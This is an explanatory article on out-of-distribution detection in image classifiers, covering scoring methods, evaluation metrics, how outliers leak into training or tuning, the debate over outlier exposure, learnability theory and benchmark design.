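# Keeping out-of-distribution data unseen before deployment, and training on known outliers

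## Out-of-distribution detection and the points where outliers can enter

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the part of machine learning that deals with inputs outside the fixed list of classes a classifier learned from labelled examples. An OOD detector should flag such inputs when the classifier is in use, so that a person or a more cautious system can take over. Detectors range from a one-line formula on the classifier's output to separately trained networks. Researchers disagree about the formula, and also about whether developers may use examples of unknown things while building the detector or must keep all such examples out of it until the system is in use.

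### The forced choice

CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Show a classifier trained on it a photograph of an apple, and the answer will be one of those ten words. The reason lies in the network's last step. For each class the network computes a raw number, the logit, and the softmax function turns the ten logits f₁ to f₁₀ into probabilities:

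pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f₁₀))

The ten probabilities add up to 1 for any picture. There is no logit for "apple", so all of the probability is divided among the known classes. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) gives examples of the resulting errors in a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection whose usual version has 1,000 classes. The network labelled a picture of rocks as a baseball and an unfamiliar fish as a hammerhead shark.

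The exponential makes it unlikely that the apple will get about 10% for each class, because it turns modest differences between logits into large differences in probability. If one logit exceeds each of the other nine by 5, its class receives 94% of the probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the digit it picked was 91%.

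### What counts as out of distribution

In-distribution (ID) data come from the classes and sources the classifier was trained to handle, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from elsewhere. An unknown class is one missing from the classifier's label set, such as apples or mountains for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

An input can differ from the training data by belonging to a new class (semantic shift) or by showing a familiar class with a changed appearance (covariate shift), such as a blurred dog. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering about forty detection methods, treats the blurred dog as ID because "dog" is still the right answer. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026), however, counts skin photographs with ink marks on them as OOD, although the diagnoses stay the same. The debate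 over using outliers before deployment is mostly about unknown classes, where the label set determines what is OOD.

Unknown classes also vary in how similar they are to the ID classes. Near-OOD classes are very similar, as pickup trucks are for a classifier trained on automobiles and trucks, while far-OOD classes are plainly different. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two other collections of object photographs, in the near group, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery in the far group. They could not sort by meaning for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so they grouped the outlier datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them. That makes "near" and "hard" the same by construction, which is one reason to check how a paper chose its near-OOD group when it reports a near-OOD result.

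### Score and threshold

Most detectors come down to two parts. The OOD score S(x) is a number that should be high for foreign inputs and low for familiar ones. The threshold λ turns it into a decision: the detector flags x when S(x) ≥ λ. (Many papers flip the sign, so that a high score means ID.)

Hendrycks and Gimpel's own proposal is still the usual baseline. It takes the largest of the softmax probabilities, the maximum softmax probability or MSP, and uses its negative as the OOD score:

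S(x) = −maxᵢ pᵢ

Suppose the CIFAR-10 classifier assigns the apple a 55% probability of being an "automobile" and less to every other class, and assigns a clear picture of a truck a 99% probability of being a "truck". Their MSP scores are −0.55 and −0.99, so a threshold of −0.7 flags the apple as out-of-distribution but not the truck. MSP is a post-hoc score, meaning it uses an already trained classifier without changing its training. Computing it requires no outliers.

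### Measuring a detector

A detector's quality depends on the threshold, so researchers prefer a measure that doesn't require one. The most common is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of outliers caught against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a random outlier gets a higher OOD score than a random ID example. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

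Suppose three outliers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four ID examples score 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The outlier at 0.9 scores higher than all four ID examples, the one at 0.6 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two. The outlier scores higher in nine of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 75%.

Only the order of the scores matters, so a score can be useful even when the confidence behind it is far too high. The digit classifier gave noise images 91% confidence, but MSP still reached an AUROC of 90% on them because real digits usually received even higher confidence.

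The second measure, FPR95, is the share of ID examples wrongly flagged at a single threshold, the one that catches 95% of the outliers. With only three outliers, catching 95% means catching all three, so the threshold has to drop to 0.4. At that threshold the detector also flags the ID examples at 0.5 and 0.7, so FPR95 is 50%.

FPR95 depends on which class is treated as positive. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat outliers as positive, as do Zhang and colleagues, so their FPR95 measures false alarms. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat ID data as positive, so their FPR95 measures misses, the share of outliers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of the ID data. In the small example, accepting all four ID examples puts the threshold just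 above 0.7, so the outliers at 0.6 and 0.4 are also accepted and FPR95 is 67%, compared with 50% under the first convention. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found papers that cite one another but switch between the conventions without saying so. The ID-positive version is still in use, for instance in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). AUROC is the same under both conventions, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores doesn't change whether each pair of ID and outlier examples is ranked correctly.

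Zhang and colleagues report that, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, MSP has an AUROC of 88.0% on near-OOD classes and 90.7% on far-OOD ones. With ImageNet, the figures are 76.0% and 85.2%. With CIFAR-100 the order reverses, to 80.3% near and 77.8% far, so resemblance to the ID classes is only a rough guide to difficulty. Anthony and colleagues report a more striking reversal on photographs of reddish skin lesions, where a detector based on distances in the network's internal features caught red ink much better than black ink, although red is closer to the colour of the lesions. Changes in the appearance of known classes also make detection harder. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of these classes to the ID side of the ImageNet test, MSP's near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%.

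### Six places where outliers can get in

A detector comes into being in stages, and OOD data can enter at every one of them, sometimes without anybody intending it.

Outliers can first enter during pretraining. Most developers now start with a network already trained on a huge image collection and adapt it to their own classes, and that collection may well contain the "unknown" classes. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) took networks pretrained on ImageNet, retrained only the last layer on CIFAR-10, and tested them with new ImageNet pictures of other classes. MSP reached an AUROC of 95.8% with a network pretrained using ImageNet's labels, but 69.4% with one of the same architecture pretrained without labels using MoCo v2, although the two were almost equally accurate on CIFAR-10. Exposure to the outliers during pretraining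 therefore affects detection but does not always improve it. Such exposure is also hard to rule out. Anthony and colleagues excluded models such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images on the web, because the pretraining data probably included their test sets or similar pictures. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists this leakage among the open problems for that family of detectors.

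Outliers can enter most easily through training on the developer's own data. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be unconfident on a chosen set of outliers, the exposure set, in the hope that this carries over to others. Outliers can also get into training by mistake. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that labeled a class as OOD even though the model had trained on it. The detector correctly treated the class as familiar, and its AUROC was 0.326, far below chance. After the researchers removed the class and retrained the model, the AUROC was 0.911.

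Outliers can also enter during tuning. Many scores contain constants, which researchers commonly set by trying several values on sample outliers, called tuning outliers. ODIN, by Liang and colleagues, divides the logits by a constant T before the softmax and nudges every image by a small amount ε. They tried ten values of T and 21 of ε. For each outlier dataset, they set aside 1,000 images, kept the pair of values that worked best on those, and tested on the rest of the same dataset. Although the classifier never trained on outliers, the detector was therefore tuned to each outlier dataset before being tested on it. Zhang and colleagues list this among the field's erroneous practices. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning outliers seemed to matter little.

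Outliers can also enter less conspicuously, through the choice of a checkpoint or a method. A training run saves several versions of the network, and OpenOOD v1.5 uses its validation outliers to pick the best one as well as to set constants. No method in that benchmark led on every dataset, so a developer who chooses a method by its test results has let the test outliers influence the design, even if the method itself uses no outliers.

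The threshold is the last thing to set before use. AUROC can be computed without choosing one, but *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) points out that any practical system needs a single global threshold. Papers differ on how the threshold is usually set. *Rainproof* (2022), a paper on text generators, says developers usually calibrate it on OOD samples, though its own method uses only ID data and lets at least 80% of those samples pass. *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) says it is usually set on ID data so that, for example, 95% of the data passes. Setting the threshold at 95% limits false alarms to about 5% of ID inputs but doesn't show how many outliers the detector will catch.

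The final test has to use outliers, since there is no other way to find out whether the detector catches any. These test outliers do no harm as long as the developer doesn't use the result to change the method. If the developer sees a poor result, adjusts the method and runs the test again, the test outliers have become tuning outliers.

### Three strengths of separation

Anyone who lets outliers in at an early stage will want to test on different ones, and "different" can mean three things.

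Two sets are image-disjoint if they share no examples. Hendrycks and colleagues took their exposure set for CIFAR classifiers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from the web, and removed every picture that also appears in CIFAR. But both CIFAR datasets were drawn from the same collection, so a detector trained on this exposure set and tested on the apples in CIFAR-100 may already have seen many other pictures of apples from that collection.

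Zhang and colleagues require their training, tuning and test outliers to be class-disjoint, meaning that the sets share no classes. To build an exposure set for CIFAR, they started with the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR classes, leaving 597. However, one of their test sets is Tiny ImageNet, which also comes from ImageNet. They attribute the strong near-OOD result of outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 to the resemblance between the exposure set and this test set.

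Two sets are source-disjoint if they share no dataset of origin. Datasets differ in framing, resolution and subject, and a detector can learn these differences instead of learning to detect novelty. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much this affects results. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, they fitted a linear score on half of an outlier dataset and tested it on the other half, which gave an average AUROC of 94.5% over several datasets. When they instead fitted the same kind of score on only the other outlier datasets, the average was 74.7%, below the 80.8% of a score fitted on no outliers. The fitting and test images were separate in both arrangements, so a check for shared images would have found nothing.

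A new source does not by itself guarantee new classes, as the 203 discarded ImageNet categories show, so a careful test needs to separate both source and classes. Papers do not always make clear which separation they mean. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) forbids exposure data from the datasets used in testing, and says that the original form of outlier exposure permits some overlap with the test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues call for disjoint sets, though for CIFAR they enforced only the removal of shared images. The distinction between source and classes also applies to ID data and outliers. In one experiment in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), 100 ImageNet classes serve as ID data and 800 others as the exposure set. Because both sets come from the same source,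 the detector cannot succeed in training by telling one dataset from another.

### The disagreement

A strict rule bars developers from using any OOD example for training, tuning or selection before deployment. The rationale is that an unknown class stops being unknown once the developer has used it, and that a detector prepared with outliers may have learned only those outliers. Bendale and Boult made a related distinction early on between "known unknowns", which can always be gathered into an extra class, and other unknowns, which nobody can collect in full. Supporters of outlier exposure accept that the collection will never be complete, but they argue that varied outliers are easy to collect in large numbers, that a model can learn from them what unfamiliar input tends to look like, and that testing on separate outliers will show whether it has. The two sides disagree about how well that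 learning carries over to classes nobody thought to collect, and about how separate the test outliers must be from the training outliers before a good result counts as evidence.

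## Deciding what a detector may see before deployment

Before choosing a score or a network, a developer has to decide which outliers, if any, to use in building the detector, because this choice limits what a test of the finished detector can show. An AUROC of 95% on photographs of apples is impressive if the developer used no outliers of any kind, but much less so if the developer trained the detector on a thousand other photographs of apples. There are other levels of access besides the strict rule, which allows no outliers before deployment, and outlier exposure, which trains the detector on known outliers.

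### Five levels of access

At the lowest level, the developer uses no outliers before the final test and sets the weights, constants and threshold from ID data alone. A good result then supports the broadest claim of any level, that the detector catches classes like the tested ones without training or tuning on any unknown class. The claim doesn't extend to other kinds of outliers, since a test on textures and house numbers covers very little of what might turn up.

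The developer can also make synthetic outliers. One method is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces fake images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025), a dissertation, presents two others. Virtual Outlier Synthesis creates artificial points among the network's internal features, near the edges of the known classes, and Dream-OOD generates whole pictures with a text-guided diffusion model. If the generator was trained only on ID data, a good result supports the same claim as before. If it was trained on captioned web pictures, those very probably included apples, and some of that information may reach the detector through the generated pictures.

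Detectors trained using only the ID data detect outliers less well than those also trained on real outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted images as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. Training with a GAN raised their CIFAR-10 detector's AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and fine-tuning the same network on real, varied outliers raised it to 97.2%.

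At the third level, the developer tunes the score on some outliers but trains the classifier without them. A good result on different outliers shows that the score works and that its settings carry over to other unknown classes. Tuning on outliers weakens the test more when the developer fits more. ODIN has only two constants to tune, so it can memorise little about a dataset, whereas Lee and Kang's fitted score did much worse on datasets left out of the fit.

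At the fourth level, the network itself trains on an exposure set of outliers whose classes do not appear in the test. A good result shows that what the network learned from some unknown classes carries over to others, but only to others that differ from the exposure set about as much as the test set does. If both sets come from the same source, the detector may have learned only to recognise that source.

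The most permissive option is to train the detector on examples of the outliers expected in use. A hospital whose finger X-ray classifier sometimes receives wrist X-rays by mistake could collect a few hundred wrist X-rays and train on them. The task then becomes ordinary classification with one more class, and a good result shows that the detector will recognise new wrist X-rays. That may be all the hospital needs, but it doesn't show whether the detector would flag other outliers, such as elbow X-rays.

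### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Much of the argument over these levels uses a vocabulary that goes back to Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary who in 2002 spoke of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, combined his remark with an earlier classification from their own field. Open-set recognition is a close relative of OOD detection, in which a classifier must label the known classes correctly and reject everything else. Their four categories are:

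- Known known classes, which have labelled training examples.
- Known unknown classes, whose examples the developer has and has marked as belonging to none of the known classes. Background pictures are typical, and the examples need not form a meaningful class.
- Unknown known classes, which have no training examples, although the developer has other information about them, such as a list of their attributes.
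- Unknown unknown classes, about which the developer has neither examples nor information.

In one illustration, the handwritten digits 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9 are the known classes, the letters Z, I, J, Q and U are known unknowns, and the remaining digits are unknown unknowns. A detector that has learned to reject those five letters could still mistake a 7 for a 1.

Papers define "known unknown" and "unknown unknown" differently. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls an input a known unknown if the model is unsure about it, and an unknown unknown if the model usually gets it wrong with high confidence. Geng and colleagues classify inputs by what data the developer had, not by how the model reacts, and theirs is the meaning needed for the debate over the strict rule. Under their definition, apples are an unknown unknown for a developer who has only CIFAR-10,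 and become a known unknown once they are added to the exposure set.

### The case for the strict rule

The first argument for the strict rule is that a class used in training is no longer unknown, even if its label is "none of these". Geng and colleagues define open-set recognition (OSR) as training on the known known classes alone, and describe a model that also uses known unknowns as one with an explicit "other" class. In another survey, *Managing the unknown* (2023), Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues write that training on OOD data "clashes with the assumptions made in OSR".

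The core assumption is that the unknown classes appear only in use. The field's central quantity, open space risk, reflects it:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier accepts an input as a known class and 0 where it does not, S is the whole space under consideration, and O is open space, the part of S far from all known data. The ratio is the share of the accepted region that lies in open space. Geng and colleagues count known unknowns among the known data, so the neighbourhood of an exposure set is not open space. A detector that learns to reject inputs there still accepts just as much of open space. To accept less of it, the detector would have to reject inputs unlike anything in training.

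Practice is looser than the definition. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018), Dhamija, Günther and Boult trained open-set classifiers with negative examples from some classes and tested them on examples from other classes. They found that a background class helped but was "generally insufficient" against unseen classes, so they designed new losses for training on the negatives. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also lists known unknowns among the training data for open-set recognition.

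The argument from definition is also too weak to justify the strict rule. It shows that apples cannot serve as test outliers for a detector trained on apples, but it gives no reason to think that this training made the detector worse at catching mountains. A developer could check that by testing the detector on mountains.

Defenders of the rule that a detector should see no outliers before deployment also argue that nobody can sample the full range of possible outliers. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* calls the set of imaginable unknown unknowns infinite, while every training set is finite. According to *OpenGAN* (2021), classifiers trained on a set of outliers easily overfit to it and do poorly on outliers from another dataset. Its remedy is to add generated outliers to the real ones in training, so it does not follow the rule itself. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh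 and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, add that outliers collected in advance may be a poor match for those met in deployment, and that removing in-distribution examples from the collection takes a lot of work. There is also some evidence that training on outliers can do harm. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 detector on most sets of unknown classes but not on handwritten digits, and it lowered the classifier's accuracy on known classes with a changed appearance by more than ten points.

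Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, give the most detailed version of the sampling argument, which they use against adding a "None" class to a classifier. They first ask whether None should include every possible arrangement of pixels or only natural photographs. Either way, a finite training set has to represent the diversity of the class. They consider the most serious problem to be that the model would have to become much more complex to capture that diversity, and more so as images get larger. They allow that a None class might work for small, simple inputs. They also warn that a detector can look excellent in a test that separates ID data from one outlier dataset and still fail on an outlier unlike that dataset.

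Not all of Shafaei and colleagues' objections to a None class apply to outlier exposure, which lowers the classifier's confidence on outliers without adding a class. Hendrycks and colleagues tried both designs and found that classifiers with a reject class did less well, even with outlier exposure. This supports the objections to a None class and suggests that training on outliers without one avoids part of the problem. Shafaei and colleagues' points about definition and sampling apply to any exposure set, however the developer uses it. Their evaluation scheme, OD-test, allows one outlier dataset for fitting the detector and tests on others, so even they do not follow the strict rule.

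### The case for known outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the cues a network learns from some outliers also work on others. For example, a house-number classifier that they exposed to web photographs became better at flagging emojis and letters of the alphabet, which look little like those photographs. If the claim holds, the exposure set does not have to cover the range of possible outliers, and the sampling argument is much weaker. It then matters how varied the exposure set is and whether the cues also work on near-OOD classes.

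Supporters of exposure also consider it wasteful to ignore data that cost almost nothing to collect. Even under the strict rule, a detector built from ID data alone has a scoring formula that amounts to a guess about how outliers differ from ID data. MSP, for instance, depends on the classifier being less confident about outliers. Supporters would rather base that guess partly on examples.

The third argument concerns systems whose outliers are largely predictable. Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that once a system has a task and a place of use, some outliers become far more likely than others. One of their tests uses finger X-rays as ID data, and X-rays of elbows, forearms, hands, upper arms, shoulders and wrists as outliers. A hospital could list most of these before installing the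 system, and it would be odd to leave them out of training just to keep them unseen for testing. Doorenbos and colleagues conclude instead that invented outliers are inadequate and that the detector should learn from those that appear in use.

An exposure set can be incomplete even when the list of outliers is predictable. The hospital can train on the wrists and hold out some other body parts for testing, which gives it evidence at both the fourth and fifth levels of access.

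### What the learnability theorems prove

Part of the dispute has a mathematical answer. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when training without outliers can come with a guarantee. They used PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of when a finite sample is enough to learn a rule.

The learner receives n labelled examples from an ID distribution, D_in. In use, a share α of the inputs comes from an outlier distribution, D_out, that the learner has never seen. The risk of a rule h, meaning its average loss, is then

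R^α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

where R_in counts errors on ID inputs and R_out counts accepted outliers. A domain space is a set of pairs (D_in, D_out) that might occur. OOD detection is learnable in that space if a single algorithm comes ever closer, as n grows, to the lowest risk that any available rule could reach, at a rate that holds for every pair in the space.

The first theorem is that detection is not learnable if the space contains all pairs, because ID data and outliers can overlap. In an extreme case, there is one known class, each error has a loss of 1, and the outliers look exactly like the ID data. Accepting everything causes errors only on outliers, so it is the best rule if outliers are rare. Flagging everything causes errors only on ID inputs, so it is best if outliers are common. If the two kinds of input are equally common, every rule has a risk of 1/2. The training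 data contain no information about α or D_out, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between these rules.

Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that must hold for detection to be learnable:

inf R^α(h) = (1 − α) inf R_in(h) + α inf R_out(h)

"inf" is the lowest value that any available rule can approach. The condition requires that one rule can do as well on the mixture as two rules, each chosen for one part, do on their own parts. In the example, the left side is 1/2 and the right side is 0. Partial overlap also breaks the condition if each of the two rules could be perfect on its own part, and more ID data cannot fix the failure in either case.

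Detection can still be unlearnable when no input can be both ID and an outlier. The second theorem proves this for cases where every input can be flagged by at least one rule, there is no limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept, and the rules have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. It is finite for the usual neural networks, and a finite VC dimension normally guarantees success in ordinary supervised learning.

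*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened this result. It showed that detection without overlap is still not learnable in general, even with no limit on the rules and when the required number of examples can differ between pairs of ID and OOD distributions. This is because any finite set of ID examples fits infinitely many pairs. For example, the images that fall between two training photographs of dogs may show more dogs or an animal outside the training classes.

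One restriction that makes detection learnable is a finite number of possible inputs. Fang and colleagues prove that, when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data don't overlap, some fully connected network can learn detection if and only if the input space is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the guarantee is hard to use. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^7398 different images. A detector can succeed by accepting only inputs it has already seen, but it may need a similar number of samples to do so.

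A gap between ID data and outliers is more useful. Fang and colleagues show that if every outlier lies more than some distance τ from every ID input, detection is learnable with suitable rules and a bounded input space, and a detector using distances to the nearest training examples achieves it. Garov and Chaudhuri describe a general procedure that accepts an input only if it would not be an outlier under any pair that fits the training data. With a gap of τ, the procedure accepts inputs within τ of a training example and flags the rest. It never accepts an outlier, and its false alarms decrease as more examples fill in the ID region. If the developer also knows a limit on the size of that region, the number of examples needed is limited too.

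Fang and colleagues also show that when only finitely many ID distributions are possible, detection is learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single rule is close to the best possible on the ID data and on every outlier distribution that might accompany it. This condition is most doubtful for near-OOD classes, because they may overlap with the ID data, and they leave a theory of near-OOD detection as an open question. They get broadly similar results when they measure performance by AUROC instead of risk, and conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

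Under the strict rule, which allows no outliers before deployment, the theorems show that any guarantee for a detector depends on an assumption about where the outliers lie. They do not predict that the detector will fail on any particular unknown class. Every algorithm does badly on some pair of distributions in the space, but that pair may never occur in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks because real data have helpful properties such as gaps.

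The theorems don't support outlier exposure either. Fang and colleagues leave it out of their theory, calling access to OOD data a strong assumption that may not hold in the real world. An exposure set alone would not remove the impossibility. If the real outliers may follow any distribution, the developer learns nothing about them from examples of a different one. The developer has to assume some connection between the exposure set and the real outliers.

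Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made that connection explicit. For a model trained with outlier exposure they prove, under certain assumptions, a bound of this form:

risk with real outliers ≤ lowest risk with exposure outliers + c · L · W + sampling error

Both risks include the errors on ID data, and c is the weight that training gives to outliers. L limits how fast the loss can change as an input changes. W is the Wasserstein distance between the exposure set's distribution and that of the real outliers, which is roughly how far, on average, examples from the first would have to move to match the second. Collecting more data of the same kind shrinks the sampling error but not the term with W. The formula is an upper bound, so a large W removes the guarantee but does not show that the detector will fail. For example,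 a distant exposure set helped the house-number classifier learn to flag emojis. Wang and colleagues try to reduce the term with W by training against the worst outlier distribution within a chosen distance of the exposure set.

### Learning from inputs gathered in use

The strict rule covers the period before deployment, and several methods use data that arrives afterward. A deployed classifier receives unlabelled inputs, including real outliers from the environment where it is used. Katz-Samuels and colleagues use these inputs to train a detector with their method, WOODS. They model the inputs as a mixture in which an unknown share π are outliers, and nobody has to label which ones.

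The training has one goal and two constraints. It makes the detector accept as few of the unlabelled inputs as possible, while flagging at most 5% of the labelled ID examples and keeping the classifier's own error low. To see why this works, suppose that 10% of the stream are outliers and the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. It then accepts

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × q = 85.5% + 0.1 × q

of the stream, where q is the share of outliers it accepts. With the first part held in place by the constraint, the only way to lower the total is to lower q. The method gets harder as outliers get rarer, and the error term in the authors' guarantee grows in proportion to 1/π.

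Their experiments also measure how much the fifth level of access differs from the fourth. They used CIFAR-100 as ID data, with 10% outliers in the stream, and tested on five outlier datasets. The outliers in the stream were either from the same dataset as the test outliers or random web images. The table gives FPR95 with ID data as the positive class, which is the share of outliers accepted, so lower is better.

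| Detector | House numbers | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 84.6% | 79.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, no outliers | 57.5% | 59.6% |
| WOODS, random web images in the stream | 71.7% | 54.3% |
| WOODS, test dataset in the stream | 0.5% | 11.5% |

The Mahalanobis detector, which is trained without outliers, measures how far an input's features lie from those of the known classes, taking their spread into account. WOODS did far better than this detector when the stream contained the kind of outlier used in the test. When it did not, the average advantage fell to about five points, and the Mahalanobis detector was ahead on house numbers. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on outliers from the same dataset as those in the test.

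Doorenbos and colleagues work with far fewer outliers. In their setting, Iterative Deployment Exposure, the first detector is built from ID data alone. After each batch of inputs, the current detector labels everything collected so far as ID or outlier, and a new detector trains on those labels. Their method, CSO, starts by comparing how far an input lies from the ID examples with how far it lies from the inputs flagged so far. As flagged inputs accumulate, CSO relies more on an ordinary two-class network, and once there are 300 it relies on that network alone.

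They tested CSO on chest X-rays, finger X-rays and photographs of the retina. In the chest test, they trained on 4,261 healthy scans and then ran CSO on ten batches of 50 scans, each with about ten diseased scans. CSO's AUROC averaged 90.9% over the batches, compared with 85.3% for a Mahalanobis detector that did not learn from deployment inputs. On finger X-rays the gain was only one point, from 90.8% to 91.8%. Learning from deployment inputs can also make detection worse. Four of the rival methods did worse on average over the three tests than the fixed Mahalanobis detector. One was SAL, a method from Du's dissertation that picks likely outliers from unlabelled data and trains a classifier on them. Doorenbos and colleagues argue that methods of this type need hundreds of outliers, which a hospital may not have.

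Whether these methods follow the strict rule depends on the version of the detector. The first detector in Iterative Deployment Exposure follows it, because it is built without any outliers from the deployment site. WOODS has no such first version, because its classifier is deployed before the trained detector is available. Its experiments also used some examples from the outlier distribution for validation, so anyone copying the procedure would have to identify a few outliers by hand.

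Every later version has learned from outliers before it goes into service, so its test results support only the narrower claims of the fourth and fifth levels. The medical tests used new images of kinds of outlier already seen in training, so the gains apply to outliers that recur. This improvement helps a hospital that keeps receiving the same kinds of misdirected scans. Detecting the first scan of a new kind still depends on how well the detector works without examples of that kind, and so does the learning that follows. If the first detector accepts such scans as ID, the next one trains on them as ID and may become more likely to accept them.

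## Choosing the unknown classes: separate datasets or a split of one dataset

A developer who has only labelled ID data needs a source of test outliers. According to Barcina-Blanco and colleagues, researchers in OOD detection usually keep one whole dataset as ID data and take outliers from other datasets, while researchers in open-set recognition split the classes of a single dataset into known and unknown ones. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built several image datasets and found that the choice of outliers influenced the results more than the choice of detection method. They also argue that some established benchmarks are too easy to be informative and that others contain outliers that are practically undetectable.

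### Outliers from other datasets

Suppose the ID data are CIFAR-10 and the outliers come from separate datasets of house numbers, textures and scenery. The developer can train on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, test the same classifier that will be deployed, and use that one model with any number of outlier datasets. But a detector can do well by reacting to a dataset's cameras, cropping or compression rather than to the new objects.

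Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, tested how well colour alone can identify outliers. Their detector models the pixel values of CIFAR-10 in each colour channel as a mixture of three bell curves, and flags pictures whose pixels are improbable under that model. They measured its performance by average precision, which is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, averaged over thresholds as the detector catches more of them. Perfect separation gives 100%, and guessing gives the share of outliers in the test.

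The colour detector scored between 97% and 99.8% on four of five standard outlier datasets. It scored only 58% on the fifth, which consists of patches cropped from scene photographs, but a measure of how much edge a picture contains scored about 87.5% there. Ahmed and Courville then withheld each CIFAR-10 class in turn to serve as the outliers. The colour detector averaged 11.2% on this test, where guessing would give 10%.

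Resizing makes the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues leave the resized versions of two popular outlier datasets out of OpenOOD v1.5 because the obvious artifacts in them make detection trivial. Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that two datasets can both contain dogs, so a test that counts one dataset as ID and the other as OOD rewards a detector for telling CIFAR dogs from ImageNet dogs. When they redesigned the tests around what the pictures show, existing methods performed much worse.

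House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 pictures in both class and appearance, so a detector can flag them by picking up either difference. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) call the usual pairs of datasets relatively arbitrary, and note that one strong network had already reached an AUROC above 99.5% on CIFAR-10 against house numbers. They reserve "near-OOD" for pictures that look like the ID data but show something else. They used a GAN to produce such pictures, and leading detectors did consistently worse on them.

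However, the models that did better on the generated pictures also did better on the usual datasets. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) similarly found that methods that do well on separate datasets tend to do well on class splits. So a test on separate datasets may rank detectors reasonably well even when its scores greatly overstate how well they detect new classes from a familiar source.

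### Splitting the classes of one dataset

The alternative is to train on some classes of a dataset and test on the rest. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) lists the standard versions. CIFAR-10 is split into six known and four unknown classes, and Tiny ImageNet into 20 known and 180 unknown. In a hybrid version, the model trains on four CIFAR-10 classes, and the 10 or 50 unknown classes come from CIFAR-100. Researchers usually repeat each test on five different splits and average the results.

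When the known and unknown pictures come from one dataset, a detector can no longer identify the outliers by camera or file format. It may still rely on the setting, because pictures of a class often share one. Ahmed and Courville mention that people usually photograph ringneck snakes in somebody's hand and race cars on a track, so a detector might react to the hand or the track. They recommend withholding several classes in turn instead of using one fixed split, which may happen to favour a method that exploits such settings.

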